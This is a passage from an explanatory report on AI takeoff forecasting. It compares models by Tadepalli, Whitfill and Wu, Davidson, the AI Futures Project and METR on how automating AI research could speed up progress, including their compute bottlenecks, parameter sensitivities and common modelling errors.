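The value of *k* is less certain. It comes from 96 tasks whose lengths METR measured by having skilled people complete them, and only 15 took longer than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, so we can't tell from the data how much research consists of projects that take months. If such projects make up much of the work, *k* is lower and each doubling of the time horizon automates less. Fitting the tail from one hour instead of four gives a *k* of 0.52, which lowers the capability returns to about 1.4. The returns fall to 1 when *k* is about 0.38, where each doubling automates only 23% of the remaining work.

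Length may also be a poor measure of difficulty. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work in that they are scored automatically, have a clear scope and require little outside context. An AI could handle week-long tasks of that kind and still fail at a shorter task that requires judging whether a surprising result is real. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

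### What Tadepalli's 49% means

The efficiency returns, at 1.07, are much closer to the threshold. Each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling set by human tasks about 11-fold but makes AI only about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep the pace from falling.

To test how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew random values for six inputs 200,000 times from ranges based on the published evidence.

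| | Central estimate | Middle 95% of draws | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Only the capability condition held in 37% of draws, only the efficiency condition held in 7%, and neither held in another 7%. The efficiency returns were lower than the capability returns in 80% of draws. Tadepalli considers this result more robust than the 49% of draws in which both conditions held, because the comparison doesn't depend on whether either figure is above 1.

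The 49% is the share of draws that meet both conditions, given the ranges Tadepalli chose, and not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. Because the efficiency returns are so close to 1, modest changes in those choices change the result a lot. Tadepalli weights the inference record three times as heavily as each of the three training records. Weighting all four equally would lower the efficiency returns to about 0.92 and the share of draws with returns above 1 from 56% to roughly 42%. The 49% would then fall below 42%, since an explosion needs both conditions.

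The data also come from the recent past, when chips and staff were both growing. The growth in staff is measured from late 2022, but the estimate of inference efficiency covers only April 2024 to November 2025. The model's estimate could be too low because it counts AI with better research taste than any person only as a gain in efficiency, and too high because it leaves out the compute that experiments need. With Ho and Whitfill's combined measure of staff and compute as the research input, the efficiency returns would be 0.8.

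Better measurement could narrow the range considerably. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about whether a draw produces an explosion, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

### Whether labour can replace compute for experiments

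AI researchers can save compute by choosing and designing experiments more carefully, but more thinking doesn't help much if every promising idea needs a large test. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure which of these situations is closer to reality by looking at how AI companies had combined staff and compute, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each observation includes estimates of the number of staff, the average wage, the price of renting chips and the amount of compute used for research. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that would suggest the two are good substitutes. The percentage increase in compute per employee for each 1% fall in compute's relative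 price is an estimate of σ.

Whitfill and Wu ran the test in two ways, which gave opposite answers:

- Counting all research compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, so labour could largely replace compute.
- Counting the number of experiments as large as the company's main training runs, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labour could hardly replace experiments at all.

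The answers differ because the price of a unit of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but the largest training runs use 100 times as much of it, those runs cost ten times as much. Companies were spending a growing share of their research budgets on compute, which looks like switching to something cheaper in the first test and like paying more for something they couldn't do without in the second.

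These values of σ correspond to the bottom and top rows of the table of coding and judging. If labour and experiments are equally important, 100 times as much labour increases research output 35-fold at σ = 2.58 and not at all at σ = 0.

Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They took that ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it makes the number of large experiments constant by definition. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio had changed.

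The first estimate falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of the price of compute. At 0.89, compute and labour would be complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results of this check as similar. The second estimate stays near or below zero in every check, but they all use the same one-third assumption.

Both estimates also come from years in which compute per employee was rising. In a software intelligence explosion, labour would grow while compute stayed fixed, so the ratio would fall, and by much more than it has ever changed.

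### Why the answer matters so much

In Whitfill and Wu's model, σ determines how hard it is to get an explosion from software alone. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when λ is greater than β. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of research input counts, so λ has to exceed β by a wider margin. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments caps research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative. A negative β means that improvements get easier to find as technology advances, in which case human researchers alone could have produced an explosion.

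Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, as Eth and Davidson point out, and this would remove the ceiling. If the number of experiments doubles whenever the number of AI researchers does, neither runs short relative to the other, so σ no longer matters and the threshold returns to λ greater than β.

Whitfill and Wu's second test rules this out by assuming that useful experiments must keep up with the largest models. Better software lets a company train a more powerful model on the same chips, but an experiment near that level then needs as many chips as before. The number of large experiments therefore stays the same, however efficient the software becomes. A developer might avoid this limit for a time by not making its main model more powerful. It could use small experiments to make existing AI run on much less compute, then use the larger AI workforce to plan its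 next big training run.

The dispute therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what works in large models from experiments on small ones. If experiments with a thousandth of the compute were always as informative as full-scale ones, a company could run 1,000 times as many, but the number wouldn't keep growing after that. To remove the limit altogether, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

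Developers could test this directly by ranking new methods on models of several sizes and checking how often the ranking changes at the largest size. They could also publish how much compute they use for experiments each year, which would replace the one-third assumption. Whitfill and Wu propose randomised trials, which could vary how much labour or compute research teams get. Chan and colleagues call the existing evidence mixed and want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers.

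### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

A shortage of compute may not last if AI also helps produce more of it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors at once. Progress in one sector can make research in another more productive, as when better chips let software researchers run more experiments. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

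A simplified example with two sectors shows how loops that would fade separately can explode together. Suppose that the extra research made possible by a 1% improvement in software later improves software by 0.7% and chips by 0.4%. A 1% improvement in chips later improves software by 0.6% and chips by 0.5%. Each sector's effect on itself is less than one for one, so neither could sustain growth alone. But if software improves by 3% and chips by 2%, the next round brings:

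- software: 0.7 × 3% + 0.6 × 2% = 3.3%
- chips: 0.4 × 3% + 0.5 × 2% = 2.2%

Both gains are a tenth larger than in the previous round, and they grow by another tenth in every later round. If neither sector affected the other, the gains would shrink each round.

According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth is explosive if every dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually brings back more than a dollar of output. Before automation, investing more in machines brings diminishing returns. When AI lets machines do tasks that used to need workers, more of the extra output can be reinvested in further growth.

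In a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Unautomated tasks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. This matches Tadepalli's capability condition, that the human share of the work must shrink quickly relative to the growing difficulty of research. But Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would hold back progress.

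The six-year figure is not a realistic date for infinite output, because building a chip factory takes years. The calculation is more useful for showing that a software loop with returns slightly below 1, which would not produce an explosion by itself, might still contribute to one that is slower and depends on new chips.

### When AI can do only the easier research

In Tadepalli's model, a task that AI can do stays useful forever, because research keeps requiring it. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) instead treats improvements as apples on a tree. Each can be picked only once, and AI agents can reach only the lower ones. People can reach all of them but pick more slowly for the same money.

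Suppose that agents can reach 30% of the possible improvements to an algorithm. For a week of an expert's pay, a person finds about 2% of the improvements that are left. The same money spent on agents finds about 20% of those still within their reach. (Both rates are continuously compounded.)

| Spending, in weeks of expert pay | Improvements found by people alone | Improvements found by agents alone |
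|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 19% |
| 17 | 29% | 29% |
| 50 | 63% | 30% |
| 100 | 86% | 30% |

The agents find more improvements than the people at first, but the people catch up after about 17 weeks' worth of spending, and the agents then make no further progress. A million more copies would find the first 30% of improvements sooner but nothing more, even with perfect coordination. With these figures, the cheapest plan is to spend about seven weeks' pay on agents and then switch to people. The people then find 2% of the remaining improvements for each week's pay, the same rate as without the agents.

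Each new generation of AI would therefore bring a short burst of progress rather than a lasting increase in the pace. One burst could look like a jump on a chart, but Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to appear smooth because new models arrive frequently, human discoveries create new work for agents, and AI also speeds people up.

Their main evidence is that agents' improvements have tended to be shallow. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 steps. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%, and developers have since used it in much larger models. Two of the AI-assisted contributions, which replaced slow code with faster library calls and combined two operations on the chip, cut the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%.

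The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because their contributions came after people had already made many of the large gains. Agents have also beaten people in some cases. One system wrote a GPU program that ran more than 15% faster than the best human version, using a strategy similar to that of the best human programmers but carrying it out better. All of this evidence dates from March 2026 or earlier. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimated at that time that agents could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional could in a week to a month. The limit for current models is presumably higher.

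An explosion is still possible if the agents' improvements to AI allow the next generation to find improvements that the previous one could not. Suppose that raising the agents' capability by one unit lets them find enough new improvements to raise it by another 1.2 units. Each generation then gains more than the last. If the new improvements raise it by only 0.8 units, the gains shrink and add up to five units, including the first, after which the agents need people's help to improve further. Measured by time horizons, growth is explosive if each doubling of one generation's horizon leads to more than one doubling in the next.

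The answer depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' current abilities, which could differ between parts of AI research. Cunningham and Shetty expect many easy gains in prompting and tools, where agents can test ideas with little compute. They expect fewer in pretraining, where finding out whether a change works at full scale takes a lot of time and compute. Progress could therefore accelerate while agents work through the easier areas and then stall. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need and assumes agents are plentiful, so it can't show whether a shortage of compute would stop them before then.

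Two researchers at METR (2026), who helped write a broader study of these feedback effects, add other possible causes of a slowdown, including AI skills that are useful only for research and a shortage of data. They don't find overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The table lists the assumption that would stop the acceleration in each of the models above.

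| Model | What keeps improving | What stops the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, with low efficiency returns | The share of tasks AI can do | The supply of AI labour grows too slowly to cover them |
| Tadepalli, with low capability returns | The amount of AI labour | The share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly |
| Whitfill and Wu, with σ above 1 | The amount of AI labour | Research gets harder faster than extra labour can offset |
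| Whitfill and Wu, with σ below 1 | The amount of AI labour | The number of large experiments is fixed |
| Davidson and colleagues | Software, hardware and economic output | The combined feedback loops are too weak to offset the growing difficulty of research |
| Cunningham and Shetty | The difficulty of improvements that AI can find | Too few improvements lie just beyond AI's current reach |

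## Building a complete takeoff forecast

A complete forecast has to run all these relationships together, because each one changes the inputs to the others. Forecasters do this with a simulation that repeats the same calculation for every short step of time:

1. Estimate from effective compute how much of the research AI can do.
2. Combine AI and human labour, with a penalty for duplicated work.
3. Combine that labour with the compute available for experiments.
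4. Improve the software by an amount that depends on the research effort and on how hard further improvements have become.
5. Add any new chips and start again with the higher effective compute.

One run gives a single takeoff time. To get a distribution, forecasters usually use Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the run thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

### Davidson's 2023 model

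*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) treats takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AGI. Davidson's best guess is 10,000-fold, a compromise between conflicting evidence. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which would make it about 100,000-fold. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest only about 100-fold. He considered anything from 10-fold to 100 million-fold plausible.

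He then estimated the speed in several stages, each of which changed the answer.

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate with human investment only | 8 years |
| Detailed model with human investment only | 12 years |
| Detailed model with AI doing part of the research | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with random inputs | 3 years |

In the simple estimate, developers cover the first factor of ten by using a larger share of the world's AI chips for their biggest training run. Better chips, better software and higher spending then cover the other three, at about 0.4 factors of ten a year. The detailed model adds delays and bottlenecks, which slow this growth.

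AI's own contribution cuts the 12 years to five. Under Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks, automating half of the research tasks multiplies research output by two to eight, depending on how much AI labour is available. Automating 75% of tasks multiplies it by four to 64.

The median of the simulations was 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th percentile of 12.5. The median is shorter than five years partly because Davidson redrew any set of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This reduced the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold.

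In the model from Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the share of tasks AI can do rises smoothly with effective compute, with no built-in jump. Takeoffs of less than a year happen mostly when the gap in effective compute is narrow and developers cross it by quickly assigning far more of the world's chips to one training run. Davidson put the probability of a takeoff in under a year at about 15% even if progress is continuous. He also allowed for jumps outside the model, and gave a probability of about 6% to a sudden rise worth more than ten years of earlier progress. After also accounting for delays in developing and using AI, he kept the median at three years but widened the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles to 0.3–20 years.

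The most important input was the compute needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. When Davidson lowered its median from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years. If AGI needs that little compute, developers reach it while their largest training runs still use a small share of the world's chips, so they have more room to expand quickly. The second most important input was the size of the gap between useful weaker AI and AGI. For a given AGI compute requirement, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings AGI sooner, because the weaker AI arrives earlier and speeds up the research.

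### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario, divides takeoff into three gaps between four milestones instead of modeling the economy. For each gap, it estimates how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI help or more training compute. It then divides that time by a research multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up software progress.

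| Milestone | Research multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human coder, but faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all AI research | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: far better than the best human researcher | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence: far better than the best people at every cognitive task | 2,000 | |

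The multiplier rises exponentially as AI crosses each gap. If it goes from *a* to *b* over a gap that takes *H* years of human research, the calendar time is:

time = H × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a)

For the first gap, this gives 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln 5 years, or 4.8 months. The second takes 3.6 months and the third 1.9, so AI does 118 years of human research in about ten months. The published simulation, which includes uncertainty about human research time, has a median of about a year.

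The 19 and 95 years come from assuming that research gets harder, so that equal gains in ability take equal numbers of doublings of all the research done so far. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that ten years of research would produce an AI that matches the company's median researcher, and another five would produce one that matches the best. Those five years multiply total research by 1.5, from 10 years' worth to 15. They defined the next gap as twice as large, so crossing it multiplies the total by 1.5², to about 34 years' worth, which takes 19 more years. If going from the median researcher to the best took ten years instead of five, the next gap would take 60.

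The forecast also builds up the multiplier of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher from separate parts. Making every researcher 30 times as fast speeds up research only sevenfold, because each hour of thinking comes with a thirtieth of the compute. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the speed by another three, which implies a λ of about 0.3. Making them all as good as the best multiplies it by 2.5, and the similarity of the copies roughly halves the total. The result is 26, close to the estimate of 24 based on interviews with five researchers.

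The forecast leaves out growth in training compute, which would shorten the slower takeoffs. It also treats the multipliers as known, although they are mostly guesses, so its range of outcomes is too narrow. Even so, the 80% interval for the last gap runs from 2.4 to 1,000,000 years of human research, and the interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. These dates assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

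### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the whole path from present-day AI to superintelligence. It calculates research progress in five steps.

The share of coding tasks AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. By default, the curve levels off at 105% instead of 100%, so AI can do all coding tasks at some finite level of effective compute.

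**Coding labour.** The model adds human and AI labour on each task and combines the tasks with an elasticity of substitution of one third, so tasks that AI can't do severely limit total coding labour. With unlimited AI labour on 90% of tasks, the total rises at most 32-fold. The model then applies a λ of about 0.5.

**Experiment throughput.** This is how many experiments a company can complete, and it depends on both coding labour *G* (after the duplication penalty) and experiment compute *C*:

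X = [w × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − w) × G^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

Here *w* is the weight on compute. If compute and labour have equal weight, 100 times as much coding labour raises throughput 2.9-fold, and ten times as much compute doubles it. Unlimited coding labour would raise throughput at most 87-fold.

**Research taste.** *Pseudocode for the model* describes Lifland's early prototype, in which teams choose from a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. A team with a taste of 1 picks one at random, while a team with a taste of 5 looks at five and runs the one with the largest expected gain per unit of time. The AI Futures Model instead measures taste relative to human researchers, with the median researcher at 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7. Research effort is taste multiplied by throughput, so doubling taste doubles it however scarce compute is.

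**Software.** Research effort improves software efficiency *S* according to the standard research formula. This raises effective compute, which increases both the share of coding that AI can do and AI's research taste.

Once AI does all the research, better taste can sustain acceleration by itself. In the model, taste rises in proportion to effective compute to the power *m*. If coding labour and compute stop growing, this gives:

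growth rate of S ∝ S^(m − β)

This is the earlier feedback equation with *m* in place of λ. If *m* is greater than β, progress keeps accelerating until it nears the limits of intelligence. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. It occurred in 38% of the simulations that used Lifland's inputs. In the median case, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved, which implies that *m* is about 0.8 times β.

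Many simulations without a taste-only singularity still reached superintelligence, because the number of chips kept growing and coding kept improving. The median time from Automated Coder to superintelligence was about five years. Superintelligence came within one year in 26% of the simulations and within three years in 43%.

The forecasters expected a faster takeoff than their model predicted. Lifland gave a 30% chance that takeoff would last less than one year and a 60% chance that it would last less than three, with a median of two years. Kokotajlo's median was a year and a half. Lifland's main reason was that the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also thought that companies with abundant AI labour could move to kinds of research that need less compute. He saw possible unknown errors in the model as a reason to expect a slower takeoff,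 but gave them less weight.

### The 2026 revisions

The first revision mainly changed the starting date. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters now estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

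Time horizons were a weak basis for forecasting when the Automated Coder would arrive. METR found that changing one input, which determines whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

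For the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, these take about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028. If uplift were only 1.04 in August 2026, roughly his lower bound, it would arrive around April 2030. All three methods gave similar dates, and the overall forecasts for the Automated Coder became only slightly earlier.

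The August revision also changed the takeoff part of the model in two opposing ways. The model now simulates the training run needed to turn better algorithms into a better AI, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. But Lifland raised his estimates of how quickly AI gains research taste, from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and of a top human researcher's taste, from 3.7 to 4. If nothing else changed, these higher estimates would raise *m* from about 0.8 to 0.9 times β, so each doubling of research speed from taste alone would take about 6% longer than the last, instead of 20% longer.

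Kokotajlo's estimate of 3 for the same input, which measures how fast one skill improves, would put *m* above β, so progress would accelerate rather than slow down. The AI Futures Project calls this difference in estimates the largest source of disagreement between the two forecasters about takeoff.

A reader commenting on the August update put Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before early 2029. Lifland's median remained later. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence that would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Like that 2030 date, the August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

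### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026, METR published a version with eight:

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

*L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of AI research that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ give the returns to labour and compute. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so the formula divides *L* by 1 − *f*. METR assumes that AI always does its own tasks fast enough not to hold people up.

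The share *f* follows an S-shaped curve. With inputs from the middle of METR's ranges, effective compute has to rise about 17-fold to multiply the ratio of automated to unautomated work by 2.7. If AI could do a third of the work in January 2026 (a ratio of 0.5), reaching 99% (a ratio of 99) would take a 3.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. If effective compute kept growing at METR's starting rate of 13-fold a year (fivefold from software times 2.6-fold from compute), this would take 5.9 years, until late 2031.

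The full simulation also includes the speed-up from automation, the growing difficulty of research and slower growth in compute after 2029. Its median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in METR's summary and mid-2032 in METR's detailed results. The date depends most on β and on how quickly rising effective compute increases *f*. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of its range, 99% automation arrives in 2034. By 2035, most runs produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research as at the start.

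The model doesn't forecast what happens after that, because it leaves out superhuman research taste and never lets *f* reach 100%. METR says these choices rule out faster-than-exponential growth unless the inputs grow that fast. The result also depends on METR's parameter ranges. As *f* approaches 100%, the speed-up from automation grows in proportion to effective compute to the power *v*α, where *v* is the speed of automation. If *v*α exceeded β, software progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. This can't happen in METR's ranges, where *v*α is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, but the same equations could produce an explosion with a lower β.

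METR's model also leaves out the economic growth from AI that would pay for more chips. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes this feedback, along with the costs of expanding chip production quickly. But Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that *GATE* by default limits software to 10,000 times its present efficiency, compared with a trillion times in Davidson's model. This rules out a long software explosion unless the user changes the setting.

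The table compares the four main models. Their outputs cover different periods, so the figures are not competing estimates of one quantity.

| Model | Main inputs | How it calculates progress | Median result | Most sensitive input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Training compute for AGI, size of the gap, investment | Economic growth model in which AI takes over tasks | 2.9 years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Training compute for AGI |
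| AI 2027 forecast, April 2025 | Human research time and a multiplier for each milestone | Human research time divided by the multiplier | About 1 year from superhuman coder to superintelligence | Human research time, which has the widest range |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Coding automation, research taste, compute, difficulty | Experiment throughput multiplied by taste | About 5 years from Automated Coder to superintelligence | How fast AI gains research taste |
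| METR, February 2026 | Speed of automation, returns to labour and compute, difficulty | Human labour concentrated on unautomated tasks | 99% automation of AI research in 2032 | Difficulty exponent and speed of automation |

### One run by hand

A small model with made-up but plausible inputs shows how the parts interact. It begins on the day AI can do all of a laboratory's research and ends when software is about 1,000 times as efficient, which Davidson and Houlden equate with roughly three years of recent AI progress. A forecaster who thinks that superintelligence needs more or less than that would choose a different finish. The inputs are:

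- **Copies:** 400,000 researcher-equivalents replace 4,000 human researchers. The number of copies doubles whenever software efficiency *A* doubles.
- **Duplication:** λ = 0.5.
- **Returns:** *r* = 1.25, so β = 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4. This is close to Ho and Whitfill's estimate for computer vision *before* they reduced it for scarce compute.
- **Compute limit:** However many copies there are, scarce experiments keep research effort to at most 20 times that of the human team.
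- **Starting pace:** The human team would have doubled software efficiency in six months.

Research effort, compared with the human team's, is the smaller of √(copies ÷ 4,000) and 20. If *A* starts at 1, the length of each doubling is:

6 months × A^0.4 ÷ research effort

At first, effort is √100, or 10, so the first doubling takes 0.6 months. This raises the number of copies to 800,000 and effort to 14.1, but further improvements are 1.32 times as hard to find. The second doubling therefore takes 6 × 1.32 ÷ 14.1, or 0.56 months.

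| Doubling | Copies at the start | Effort without the limit | Effort with the limit | Difficulty | Length in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 400,000 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 2nd | 800,000 | 14 | 14 | 1.3 | 0.56 |
| 3rd | 1.6 million | 20 | 20 | 1.7 | 0.52 |
| 4th | 3.2 million | 28 | 20 | 2.3 | 0.69 |
| 6th | 12.8 million | 57 | 20 | 4.0 | 1.20 |
| 8th | 51 million | 113 | 20 | 7.0 | 2.09 |
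| 10th | 205 million | 226 | 20 | 12.1 | 3.64 |

All ten doublings, including the three not shown, take 14.5 months. The human team would have needed more than 23 years. The rate of progress jumps on the first day, keeps rising for about seven weeks and then falls, even though the laboratory keeps gaining copies. The method slightly underestimates the time because it calculates difficulty only at the start of each doubling. Updating the difficulty continuously gives 16.5 months.

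If the forecaster removes only the compute limit, takeoff lasts 4.5 months and accelerates throughout. The first three doublings are the same in both runs, so the forecaster could not tell from the first seven weeks of data which run the laboratory was in. The next table shows the results of changing one other assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Takeoff with the compute limit | Takeoff without it |
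|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Ten times as many copies | 14.1 months | 1.4 months |
| *r* falls to 0.8 | 42 months | 9.1 months |
| λ rises to 0.7, with *r* unchanged | 30 months | 1.6 months |
| No doubling takes less than one month | 16.3 months | 10 months |

Running ten times as many copies shortens takeoff by less than two weeks when compute is the limit, but by two thirds when it isn't. Raising λ lengthens takeoff with the compute limit and shortens it without one. Keeping *r* at 1.25 requires β to rise to 0.56, which makes further progress harder. The extra labour more than makes up for this at first if compute isn't limited, but a laboratory with limited compute gets hardly any of that labour.

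A minimum time for each doubling, such as the time it takes to train a new model, matters most when little else slows progress. It more than doubles the length of the run without a compute limit but adds less than two months to the run with one. The choice of endpoint matters even more: a million-fold improvement takes under seven months without the compute limit and 20 years with it.

The fixed limit of 20 is also a strong assumption, since better software might let each experiment use less compute. Raising the limit to 40 shortens takeoff from 14.5 to 8.3 months. For this laboratory, a forecaster would learn more by finding out how many useful experiments the chips can support than by counting copies more accurately.

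### Common modelling errors

A takeoff forecast can mistakenly count AI's contribution to AI progress twice. The AI Futures Project found an error of this kind in its own model in 2026. The model had treated the current pace of AI progress as if people alone were producing it, and then added a speed-up from AI. Suppose effective compute is growing 12-fold a year with AI's help and would grow tenfold without it, while time horizons double three times a year. Ten more doublings then require an almost 4,000-fold rise in effective compute, but a forecaster who uses the tenfold figure calculates a rise of only 2,150-fold. If the forecaster then applies the actual 12-fold growth to this smaller requirement, the predicted date for the milestone is about three months too early.

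The speed-ups in a list often overlap too. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to estimate the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher by listing ways it would help, such as smaller experiments, better debugging and earlier stopping. Some of these overlap, because an experiment that a researcher no longer runs can't also benefit from better debugging. Multiplying the items gave 417, which they rejected in favour of the 24 and 26 from their other methods.

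A forecast can also count a bottleneck twice. Davidson and Houlden lowered their *r* to 1.2 because compute for experiments would stop growing, so using that figure in the hand calculation and also limiting research effort to 20 would count the same shortage twice.

**Takeoff forecasts can extend formulas far beyond their data.** In the AI Futures Model's formula, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher has about 45 times the median's taste. The formula assumes that each standard deviation multiplies taste by about the same factor, but the evidence for this is a survey with 12 responses, all about differences between people. Similarly, the workforce in the hand calculation grows to more than 50,000 times the size of the human team, while the experiment on rebuilding pandoc measured λ only up to 128 agents. Such a run can be informative about its first few doublings even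 if its last few are close to guesswork. Forecasters should therefore report the workforce size, compute per researcher and level of taste at which a run leaves the range of the data.

**Reading shares of simulations as probabilities.** Like Tadepalli's 49%, the 38% of simulations with a taste-only singularity depends on the chosen ranges and doesn't include the chance that the model's equations are wrong. The AI Futures Project's own forecasters adjust the model's shares. Lifland raised the model's 43% for a takeoff of under three years to 60%. A third forecaster lowered the model's 70% for an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, because the model seemed too confident. The same forecaster imposed a minimum takeoff of six months on a quarter of the runs to allow for unforeseen delays.

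The shares also depend on how the inputs vary together. Suppose fast automation and low difficulty each have a 30% chance. If a forecaster draws them independently, both occur in 9% of runs, but if they always come together, both occur in 30%. METR draws the quantities behind its parameters independently. Davidson links several of his, but suspects that he linked them too strongly, which would exaggerate the extremes.

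Agreement between methods can also be misleading. Kokotajlo became more confident when forecasts based on time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

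## Checking a forecast against what has been measured

In 2026, AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Forecasters can compare four of these figures with terms in their models.

| Measurement | Term in the models | Sign that a takeoff is starting |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per researcher | The workforce, *L* | AI does many times as much work as people |
| Share of tasks AI completes unaided | The automated share, *f* | The share left to people shrinks quickly |
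| Experiments per person | Experiment throughput, *X* | Experiments grow faster than the compute available for them |
| Capability against the earlier trend | The growth of *A* | Capability pulls further ahead of the trend each year |

If the first three measures rise but capability stays on trend, a bottleneck is probably limiting the gains from the extra work. If only capability leaves its trend, a better training method or a larger training run is the more likely cause. A software feedback loop would raise all four measures.

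### More agents per researcher

According to *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday by mid-August 2026. Before June, agents' total running time was less than the hours people worked, so the ratio more than tripled in under three months.

Spending rose just as quickly. In August, the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI's second account, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), puts the figure at $2,400 in November. Emberson uses the same kind of data to estimate the growth rate in the title of *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

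These figures measure how much AI the researchers use, and progress need not rise in proportion. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that running time doesn't measure discoveries or successful experiments. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI's workforce would be 4.1 times its human size, which would make research 2 times as fast at λ = 0.5 and 1.5 times as fast at λ = 0.3. If it were worth a quarter as much, research would be 1.3 times as fast at λ = 0.5. Scarce compute could lower all three results.

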